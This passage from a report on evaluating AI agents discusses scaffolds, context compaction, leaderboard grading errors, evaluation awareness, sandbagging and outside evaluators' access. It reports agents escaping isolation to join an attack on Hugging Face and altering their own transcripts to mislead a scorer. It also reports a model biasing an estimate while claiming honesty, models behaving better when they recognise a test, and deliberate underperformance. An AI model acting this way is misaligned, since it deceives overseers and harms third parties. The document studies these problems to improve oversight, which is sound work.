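OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. After every move, the software discarded Sol's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the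 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. In the original transcripts, Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress, which OpenAI's staff first took for a weakness of the model.

Astra scores higher with the Provider Adapter, but the record is less informative because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. In the Standard set-up, Astra can retain information only by writing it down, and ARC Prize can read these notes. They contain a shorthand that Astra made up for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for two steps of a plan.

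OpenAI reports that compaction also helped GPT-5.5 on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps. The scaffold used compaction to preserve relevant information as the run grew longer. Testing without compaction would therefore underestimate such a model.

However, compaction can delete instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction in one coding scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted the context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

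Summaries preserved the rules less well than the scores. In another test, agents rebuilding a program were forbidden to copy the original, wrap it in new code or use the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real coding sessions with users, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were to drop descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by reading its files, but it loses a rule that exists only in the conversation if the summary omits it.

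The instruction "change nothing else" could be lost in the same way in the spreadsheet run. If the agent then edits C8, a judge with the full transcript will find the instruction at the top and probably report a breach, even though it was no longer in the model's context. The evaluator needs a log of the exact context the model received at each step to tell disobedience from a lost instruction.

### Limits and retries

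Limits on tokens, steps, time and money can stop an agent that was about to succeed, and the run may then count as an ordinary failure. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on UK AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result is a lower bound on what the models could do. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, that model's scores in UK AISI's tests also kept improving up to the limits of 50 million tokens for narrow tasks and 100 million for ranges.

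An evaluation with a fixed budget is useful if the users or attackers of interest have a similar budget. A spending cap affects some set-ups more than others. ARC Prize's policy is to spend no more than $10,000 on a run, though every Astra result in the table cost more. Enforcing the cap would probably have hurt the Standard runs most, since they cost more at every setting.

Output limits can interact with the scaffold too. In Liu and Han's tests with the model Qwen3.8-27B, the coding scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two other scaffolds. The lower scores coincided with replies that the output limit had cut short and OpenCode did not continue.

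Retries within a run can let an agent recover from a failed action, but they also affect whether the model or the software decides how to respond. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of assistance. At the highest level, the software performs every critical step and the model only fills in templates, which raises the average score and hides differences between models. At the lowest level, the model does everything, including copying out the cleaned records and submitting them. Differences between models then appear, but a weak model may fail because of either a bad decision after a fault or a copying error. At the middle level, the software handles the copying and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after a fault. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent handles errors therefore has to leave that decision to the model.

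Repeated attempts at a whole task change the meaning of a pass. On its cyber ranges, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, and GPT-5.5 passed 93.33% of the scenarios. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would pass such a scenario with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

If a test required success on all five attempts, as Kirgis and colleagues' measure did, the same model would pass about one time in 100,000. The generous rule suits questions about attackers who can keep trying, but a customer who asks an airline to change one booking needs an agent that succeeds the first time.

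### Simulated users and the end of a run

Evaluators need a simulated user to observe whether an agent asks for consent, gives in to pressure, or keeps to instructions that arrive halfway through a task, as they often do in real sessions. But the simulated user adds another source of error, especially when its messages also control the grading.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this problem on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes scores, costs and records of runs. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench Airline in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and Generalist, which was meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing the database, Generalist was 13 percentage points less accurate than Tool-Calling. This made it look as if designing an agent for general use greatly reduced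 its accuracy.

In τ-bench, grading starts only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated user replies with a stop signal. The Generalist agent ended its work with one closing message, and the simulated user usually didn't reply with the stop signal. When it didn't, the software recorded the run as a failure without grading it, unless the agent had already transferred the customer. The software graded 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51% of the Generalist runs.

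Liu replayed the agents' actions and applied the benchmark's grading rule to the missing runs. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed, although the agents' actions were the same. Most of the improvement came from tasks that require only lookups, where the rule passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. All 23 newly passed runs on those tasks contained the required change, so HAL had wrongly recorded them as failures.

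The scaffolds still differ in their step limits, and only Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy directly in the system prompt. The corrected scores therefore don't isolate the effect of generality, but they no longer support the claim that generality lowers performance by 13 points.

### Plausible numbers from faulty software

Liu found three other errors on HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard. None produced an error message in the score or a number that looked impossible.

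In the second case, HAL overstated costs. Its logging tool sometimes recorded a model call twice, once in an outer layer of software and once in an inner layer, and HAL added both. This doubled the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs, while 46 were correct. For example, one run of Claude Opus 4.1 was reported to cost $149.98 but had cost $74.99. The error distorted the comparison of agents' accuracy and cost because it affected some scaffolds and providers more than others.

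In the third case, HAL's records attributed the grader's actions to agents. The grader works out the correct final state by replaying the gold actions in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds these actions to its list, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's. Liu found grader actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls but the record contained the complete correct sequence, so a judge that relied on the list would conclude that the agent had solved the task.

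Some of the extra actions are in the middle of a record, which makes them harder to remove. In his first audit, Liu looked for them only at the end, so he missed 73 Generalist runs and the audit needed a correction. He proposes labelling each action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.

The fourth case arose when τ²-bench's software graded old runs under newer rules. Liu distinguishes three examples:

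- For banking tasks, the developers announced a correction and warned that scores were not comparable. It still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- For airline tasks, a release changed the grading criteria of 14 of the 50 tasks without a warning about comparability. It changed the verdict on 77 of 800 older runs, in both directions.
- For telecom tasks, the software failed to recognise that the agent in four files worked alone, without a simulated user, and rebuilt the environment without some of its tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, but the program still printed a result.

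HAL's maintainers reproduced the three HAL errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard. The published numbers and archived records remain unchanged, so someone who downloaded the data earlier may never learn of the problem. As of 3 November 2026, τ²-bench's maintainers had not replied. Two leaderboards are too few to tell how common such errors are, but other benchmarks end runs, log calls and replay answers in the same ways. Leaderboards could expose some errors by adding a few simple figures. For example, readers would have noticed the problem with Generalist immediately if its entry had read "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%".

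### How much difference does the scaffold make?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a large difference between scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro, a test of long coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Liu and Han object that most such comparisons use one run per scaffold, while scores from repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by up to 6 points.

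One study ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 difficult tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same agent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it scored 14 points higher than another scaffold on the difficult tasks.

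These results are consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 scores. A coding agent can reread the work it saves in files, whereas an agent in the Standard set-up loses whatever it didn't put in its notes. That difference in memory probably matters much more than the differences between three complete coding products. Evaluators can't assume that a scaffold's effect on one kind of task or one model will carry over to another.

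### A standard set-up or the strongest one?

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 recommends choosing the set-up according to the claim.

| Claim | Recommended set-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | GPT-5.5 with compaction on cyber ranges |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds | METR's time horizons |
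| Safeguards can withstand misuse | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget | UK AISI's custom scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards |

The argument for using the strongest set-up is that a weak one can give false reassurance. If UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards only with simple prompts, it might have missed the technique its experts found and then automated with a custom scaffold. But no test can establish that a set-up is the strongest possible, since scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. Comparing two specially tuned agents also measures the tuning, so OpenAI advises evaluators to label this a comparison of systems.

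A standard set-up makes differences between models easier to interpret. When METR expanded its task suite and moved to new software, it reported the change and retested models under the new set-up. ARC Prize has a further reason for its Standard set-up. It expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games without special memory features.

Testing models in the same way can favour one of them. When Salle and colleagues removed earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's did not. They used only three papers and two runs of each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute over Sol was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's already offered. ARC Prize's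 co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not scaffolds built for the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies' settings differ, but considers such differences acceptable if evaluators report the settings and costs clearly.

OpenAI has an interest in these rules because evaluators test its models. Its objection to ARC Prize's set-up concerned a low score of its own, and it asks evaluators to include Codex, its coding product, as a baseline when they test its models. It also suggests Codex's open-source version as a shared scaffold for comparing different companies' models, which could favour models trained to work with it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's transcripts lost up to 29 points in another. However, OpenAI doesn't always benefit from higher scores, since a strong result on hacking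 tests can lead to restrictions on a model.

The strongest set-up therefore supports claims about what a model can do, and a standard one supports comparisons under stated conditions. OpenAI acknowledges that its playbook leaves open the question of tendencies towards misbehaviour, and notes that a scaffold which supports longer runs may change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to look for. For example, a short test may show that an agent nearly always obeys a rule in its context, but users with long sessions also need to know what it does after compaction has replaced that context with a summary that omits the rule.

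## How does behaviour come to be hidden from evaluators?

When an agent breaks a rule that a summary has dropped, an evaluator can still find the breach in the full transcript. But evaluators never see some other breaches. Suppose an evaluator finds no unrequested edits in the spreadsheet agent's runs, but customers later complain about such edits. The table lists four possible explanations.

| What happened | In the spreadsheet test | What could reveal it |
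|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded the behaviour | The harness logs only one of the two tools that can write cells | A comparison of the workbook before and after the run |
| Someone withheld, shortened or summarised the record | The evaluator receives a summary that omits the edit | The full record |
| The agent altered the record | The log contains a false entry where the edit should be | A copy that the agent could not reach |
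| The agent behaved differently because of the test | It recognises the test and leaves the other cells alone | The same task in conditions that look like real use |

### Behaviour that no record holds

In trials of parenting programmes for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), masked observers and parents can reach different conclusions. *The challenge of evaluating ADHD parenting interventions* suggests timing may be one reason. Observers visit the home once, for a fairly short session, and often miss the morning and evening routines, when most parents report the worst behaviour. A programme that makes bedtime calmer could therefore leave the observers' scores unchanged.

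Software can also fail to record behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of system resets.

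To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could check this only because they had both the board and the transcripts, and the check can't find activity missing from both. The agents also communicated in other places, though probably much less.

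Even a complete transcript may not show why an agent did something. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one attempt, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, while repeating that it was giving an honest estimate.

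As with the patient's self-diagnosis that influenced GPT-5.5, the effect becomes clear only when researchers compare many attempts with and without the bet. Betley and colleagues estimate the share of biased attempts as

b = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₁ is the share of estimates on the good side when the user mentions the bet, and p₀ is the share without it. The researchers alternate which side is good, so p₀ is 50%. If 80% of the estimates land on the good side, b is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. The formula assumes that a biased attempt always ends on the good side and that the other attempts ignore the bet.

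### Records that arrive incomplete

Evaluators can also miss evidence when someone chooses what they see. *Measures of Facilitator Competent Adherence Used in Parenting Programs* reviews how researchers check that the leaders of parenting programmes deliver them properly. It marks a study down if the leaders or assessors could choose which sessions to submit, because those sessions may not be typical. Nine of the 41 studies had low-quality sampling.

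Selection also affected the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents attacked, but not how many agents on the board declined to join in. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the board. Some of these were already in the first set.

Summaries can distort a record without anyone intending it. Betley and colleagues had both summaries and raw reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 on the estimation task. A judge found clear signs that the model recognised a test in 5.1% of the raw traces and 2.6% of the summaries. It found weak signs, such as a remark that the user might be trying to manipulate the answer, in 53% of the raw traces and 29% of the summaries. The raw traces were three to four times as long as the summaries. The two sets came from different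 attempts, so these figures don't show whether summarising removed or changed any particular remark.

Some summaries also contained what looked like an admission that the bet had influenced the estimate, but none of the raw traces did. Betley and colleagues think the summariser sometimes joined two separate remarks, one about the threshold and one about revising the estimate. An evaluator who had only the summaries would therefore have thought the model less aware of the test, and more open about its bias, than the raw reasoning suggests.

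Readers of the Hugging Face report similarly cannot see all of the agent's raw reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of it. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty, to protect its intellectual property, so they paraphrased others. They marked each paraphrase, so readers can at least tell where the agent's own words are missing.

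### Transcripts that agents altered

About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated were inaccurate in places because agents had interfered with the record of their own actions. All the cases found were small tests and easy to spot. Whenever the agents stated a purpose in their reasoning, it was to mislead an automated scorer that they expected to read the transcript. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up this check.

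The 7% is a share of transcripts, not of recorded actions. Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, so the share of false entries must be far smaller. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the sample consists almost entirely of agents that had found the board, where they could learn from one another. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often agents alter transcripts in other tests.

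It is also a minimum, because the investigators could not rule out that they had missed some changes or that an agent had edited its earlier records. They looked for subtler changes and found none, but more skilful ones would be harder to notice.

Evaluators usually trust a tool log more than an agent's own account because software writes the log. That trust now depends on whether the agent could have interfered with the software. If the log lists no write to cell C8 and a separately stored copy of the workbook shows no change there, the evaluator has good evidence that the agent left the cell alone. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if the agent could have altered both records.

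The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Sol was also one of the models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team could have read everything in the six days they had.

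On the milder interpretation of the altered transcripts, the agents were pursuing a score. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be hacked in the intended way, so many agents had no honest way to pass. The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which a human investigator would probably read. However, one agent wrote that its thoughts might not be logged, so the agents may have left their reasoning alone because they thought nobody would see it.

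On the other reading, the agents intended to deceive. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and they worked on the transcripts to give a false impression to whatever read them. An automated scorer works on an evaluator's behalf, so misleading the scorer also misleads the evaluator.

A new test could distinguish the two readings. Once an agent learns that the scorer ignores transcripts, it should stop altering its own if it only wants a high score, but continue if it wants to hide its conduct from people. The investigators could not run this test because they had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. They also warn that Sol's summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, so the evidence for the milder reading is weaker than it seems.

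### People who know they are being watched

An accurate record can still give the wrong impression if the subject behaves differently when observed. Psychologists call this reactivity. *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* describes a filmed medical appointment in which the doctor briefly left the room. The patient and his wife began talking quietly, but then she looked towards the camera and signalled to him to be silent.

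To measure reactivity, researchers need a record of what people do when they don't know anyone is observing them. *Observe Before You Leap* cites a study that hid a motion sensor in a bar of soap. People washed their hands 35% more when an observer was present than when only the sensor was recording.

The effect can be stronger for behaviour that people want to hide. *Functional Analysis Decision-Making Considerations* describes an assessment that timed how long a person took to steal food under several conditions. The person stole food more often and sooner when alone than when somebody was in the room, even somebody who paid no attention. A clinician sitting in the room would have underestimated the problem, so the paper suggests observing through a one-way mirror or on video.

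The size of the effect is much less certain for ordinary family life. *Through each other's eyes*, a paper on observations of adolescents with their parents, finds only limited evidence on whether a researcher or a recorder changes what families do. It also cites evidence that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't reflect behaviour at home, but a laboratory differs from a home in many ways besides the presence of an observer.

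Psychologists have also asked parents to make their child look good on some days and bad on others. This design measures how far parents can distort an observation when they try, which may be much further than they usually do. Similarly, when researchers instruct a model to underperform, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, they measure how much it can underperform, which may be much more than it usually does.

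Reactivity usually fades as people get used to being watched, which is one reason to film every session rather than just a few. *Behaviour settings as a way to order types of situations* describes the work of the psychologist Roger Barker, who recommended keeping the observer's interference small, defining it, and holding it constant. For a study of one child's day, he chose a seven-year-old because he thought children of that age were not very self-conscious. He used eight observers, seven of whom the child already knew. Holding the interference constant makes comparisons fairer, but it cannot show what the child would have done with nobody there.

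### Models that mention a test

A language model can recognise a test from the text it receives. OpenAI defines evaluation awareness broadly to include reasoning about a test, working out its purpose, and changing behaviour because of it. These can occur separately. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives two agents the spreadsheet task, each once in an obvious test and once in a test that looks like real work.

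| | Mentions a test: obvious | Mentions a test: disguised | Unrequested edits: obvious | Unrequested edits: disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% of runs | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Agent B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Agent A often says that it is in a test, but it behaves the same whether or not the test is obvious. An evaluator who counted only such mentions would worry about Agent A and overlook Agent B, which never mentions a test but behaves much better when the test is obvious.

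Rates of stated awareness vary widely between real models. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it tested. The tests and definitions differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

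Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. They used a probe, a simple formula that scores how test-like the internal activity is. Given one benchmark prompt and one real user's prompt, the probe at its best position in each model scored the benchmark prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet a judge found no sign of stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test. The probe's score barely predicted which responses contained such signs.

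This suggests that models can distinguish tests from real use without saying so. But benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style and topic, and the probe may partly detect those differences. The judge had also been told to choose the lower score when in doubt, so it may have missed some hints.

### Models that act on it

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers have to vary whether it recognises one. One method is steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that steering changed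 safety behaviour, but the effect differed between models.

*Do LLMs comply differently during tests?* describes a related experiment in which researchers asked models to forge an academic transcript from either Stanford or an invented "Test University University". They counted a model as complying only if it called the tool that would create the document, which avoids confusing what the model said about the request with what it did.

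Steering has a weakness, however. The pattern that researchers weaken may affect refusals directly, as well as awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested this by looking at individual neurons, the small units inside a model. For each neuron, they compared activity in sentences that mentioned a test with activity elsewhere in the same reasoning:

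d = (mean in test sentences − mean elsewhere) / standard deviation

They took the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences in either direction and held each at the average level it had outside the test sentences. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests fell too, even in responses that did not mention a test. The loss of the written remarks explained only 4–10% of this drop. About half came from losing the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, since refusals partly recovered when the researchers preserved that contribution. Unstated awareness of being tested may explain some of the rest.

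At least in QwQ-32B, the written remark therefore mostly reflects what is happening inside the model, and deleting it would barely change the behaviour. Feng and colleagues' results also make the conclusion from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment less certain, because the patterns Anthropic weakened might have supported good behaviour directly.

Researchers can get a cleaner measurement by training a model to do something harmless when it recognises a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use more type hints (optional labels in Python code) when a task looked like a test. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. One model's use of type hints was still 7.0 percentage points higher in test-like tasks, and a smaller model's was 65.3 points higher.

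*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* reports a more reassuring result with similar models. When the models reasoned normally, they mentioned nearly every test that changed their use of type hints. Substantial unstated awareness appeared only when they were told to answer at once. The two findings are compatible because Montoya and colleagues deliberately removed the remarks. A model may normally say that it recognises a test and still act on that recognition when it has no chance to say so. Both studies trained the behaviour into the models, so neither shows how often it arises on its own.

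A model's behaviour also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated remarks in Qwen3-32B's reasoning about being tested for ability from remarks about having its boundaries tested. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about ability. A single rate of stated awareness would combine the two kinds of remark and could hide both effects.

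Later training may make models mention tests more often. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and UK AISI on two versions of the open model OLMo that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they received. The newer version mentioned tests more often, and the researchers concluded that this made it look safer than it was. Feng and colleagues also found that such mentions rose substantially at the reinforcement learning stage. Their results on QwQ-32B suggest that the mentions themselves are unlikely to cause much of the apparent improvement in safety.

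### Deliberate underperformance

Models tend to look better behaved when they recognise a safety test. They can also look less capable by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, but evaluators have less evidence about sandbagging. For example, Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 found many signs that the model recognised the test but no underperformance.

Awareness of being tested doesn't necessarily affect scores. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b the same mathematical problems in exam-like and everyday wording. The exam wording made the model write longer reasoning but did not consistently improve its accuracy. An evaluator who judged effort by the length of the reasoning could easily have concluded that the model was trying harder and doing better.

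To test for sandbagging, evaluators usually give a model the same questions with and without a reason to fail. If the model scores 90% normally and 60% when it reads that a high score will lead to retraining, the 30-point drop is evidence of sandbagging, even if the model never mentions a test in its reasoning. But a model that already suspects a hidden reason to fail might score 60% both times, and the evaluator would probably record 60% as the limit of its ability.

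## How much access do outside evaluators get, and what can they claim from it?

An evaluator who suspects that a score of 60% understates the model's ability could train the model briefly on similar questions. A sudden jump in the score would suggest that the model already had the ability. The evaluator could also search the model's internal activity for signs of deliberate underperformance. A company's own researchers can do both, but outside evaluators depend on what the company lets them use.

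### Three dimensions and three levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time.

Black-box access lets evaluators send a model inputs and read what it writes. Charnock and colleagues also count access to raw reasoning traces and to versions of the model without safety training as black-box. Grey-box access adds a limited view of how the model produces its answers. For example, evaluators may fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or read log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word fragment is. White-box access opens up everything, including activations (the model's internal activity as it processes text) and gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the result.

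Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, and picks the dangerous option 2% of the time. An evaluator who samples 50 answers has a 36% chance of never seeing that option. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 2% from a single query. Log-probabilities help much less with an agent's run of several hundred steps, because no single number gives the probability of the whole behaviour.

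Access to information covers the training data, the model's deployment set-up, the company's internal test results, and its safeguards. A company can disclose each in more or less detail. For internal results, disclosure ranges from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and transcripts that evaluators can check for themselves. OpenAI once gave METR a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

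Time limits what evaluators can do with their access. With three weeks or less, they can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs and outputs, raw reasoning, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom training methods, the filters themselves |
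| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, available tools, assurances about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed make-up of the training data, scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or when release depends on the results |
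| What it supports | Basic assurance that there are no obvious dangers | Better estimates of what the model can do, and stress tests of its safeguards | The most accurate estimates, and checks on the company's own claims |

More of one dimension of access can't always make up for less of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has all the training data. Extensive documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them.

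### What counts as "appropriate" access in Europe

According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that choose to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The paper says the Code allows three standards for this. "Best practice" is what model providers generally accept, "the state of the art" goes further, and "more innovative" methods go further still. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to these standards in that order, but warn that meeting one of the first two may not be enough to comply.

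Some of this mapping is inferred. The Code's Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. But its requirement to share reasoning traces and the least restricted versions of a model applies to monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have the same access before release because the security risks are similar.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reads Appendix 3.4 as describing access for a company's in-house evaluators. On this reading, their access includes reasoning, activations and gradients where appropriate. Apollo says the EU still needs to clarify what outside evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues place activations and gradients beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, while Apollo wants the state of the art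 to include activations. A company that satisfies Charnock and colleagues' interpretation could therefore fall well short of Apollo's.

### Apollo's case for access to internals

Apollo argues that evaluation awareness has made black-box tests unreliable, especially for deception. In a joint project with OpenAI, it tested the effect of this awareness by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the two edits changed the rate in opposite directions, the remarks probably affected the behaviour. The experiment required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is far less than access to its activations.

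Apollo supports its case for access to activations with evidence from Anthropic. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview, it found unstated awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. With a newer method that translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. These methods can detect signs of awareness that don't appear in a transcript, but nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised to check them against. Feng and colleagues also found that patterns linked to awareness can contribute directly to refusals, which complicates tests that weaken those patterns.

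Apollo asks that outside evaluators get, at minimum, a model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for access to activations whenever evaluators can reasonably suspect that the model is aware of being tested or is sandbagging. If a company's own evaluators weakened a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do the same, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need to.

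Parity is the most persuasive of these requests because the company has already decided the method is worth using. Without parity, outsiders can only repeat the company's result. Apollo goes beyond the evidence when it also claims that evaluators must assume awareness always affects results. For instance, exam-like wording did not consistently change the accuracy of the small model described earlier.

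### Secrets and how to protect them

Deeper access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safety training to prepare a cyberattack. Attackers could also exploit leaked notes on how to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Evaluators who work with several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Raw reasoning is a particular concern because a competitor could train its own model to imitate it.

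Most of the proposed remedies let evaluators use the material without taking it away. A company can offer white-box tools through an interface, so the model stays on its servers, or have evaluators work on its premises. It can also issue temporary accounts, log what evaluators open, and require non-disclosure agreements. Inspectors in other industries routinely work under similar rules. Evaluators can read reasoning traces on site without keeping copies, which an imitator would need in large numbers.

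These measures can't make evaluators forget what they have learned, and they take up staff time at the company. Some of the more advanced tools are also awkward to use. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments), for example, still require all parties to be online at once. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider Level 2 feasible today. They are more cautious about Level 3, which has less of a track record.

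Secure access doesn't settle what evaluators may publish, however. In 2026 this was sometimes the tighter restriction.

### Raw reasoning from four companies

METR lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, including those on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. Anyone can download those models and inspect their internals, but only once the developer has released them.

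Access to closed models can change from one release to the next. OpenAI reports that METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. But Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

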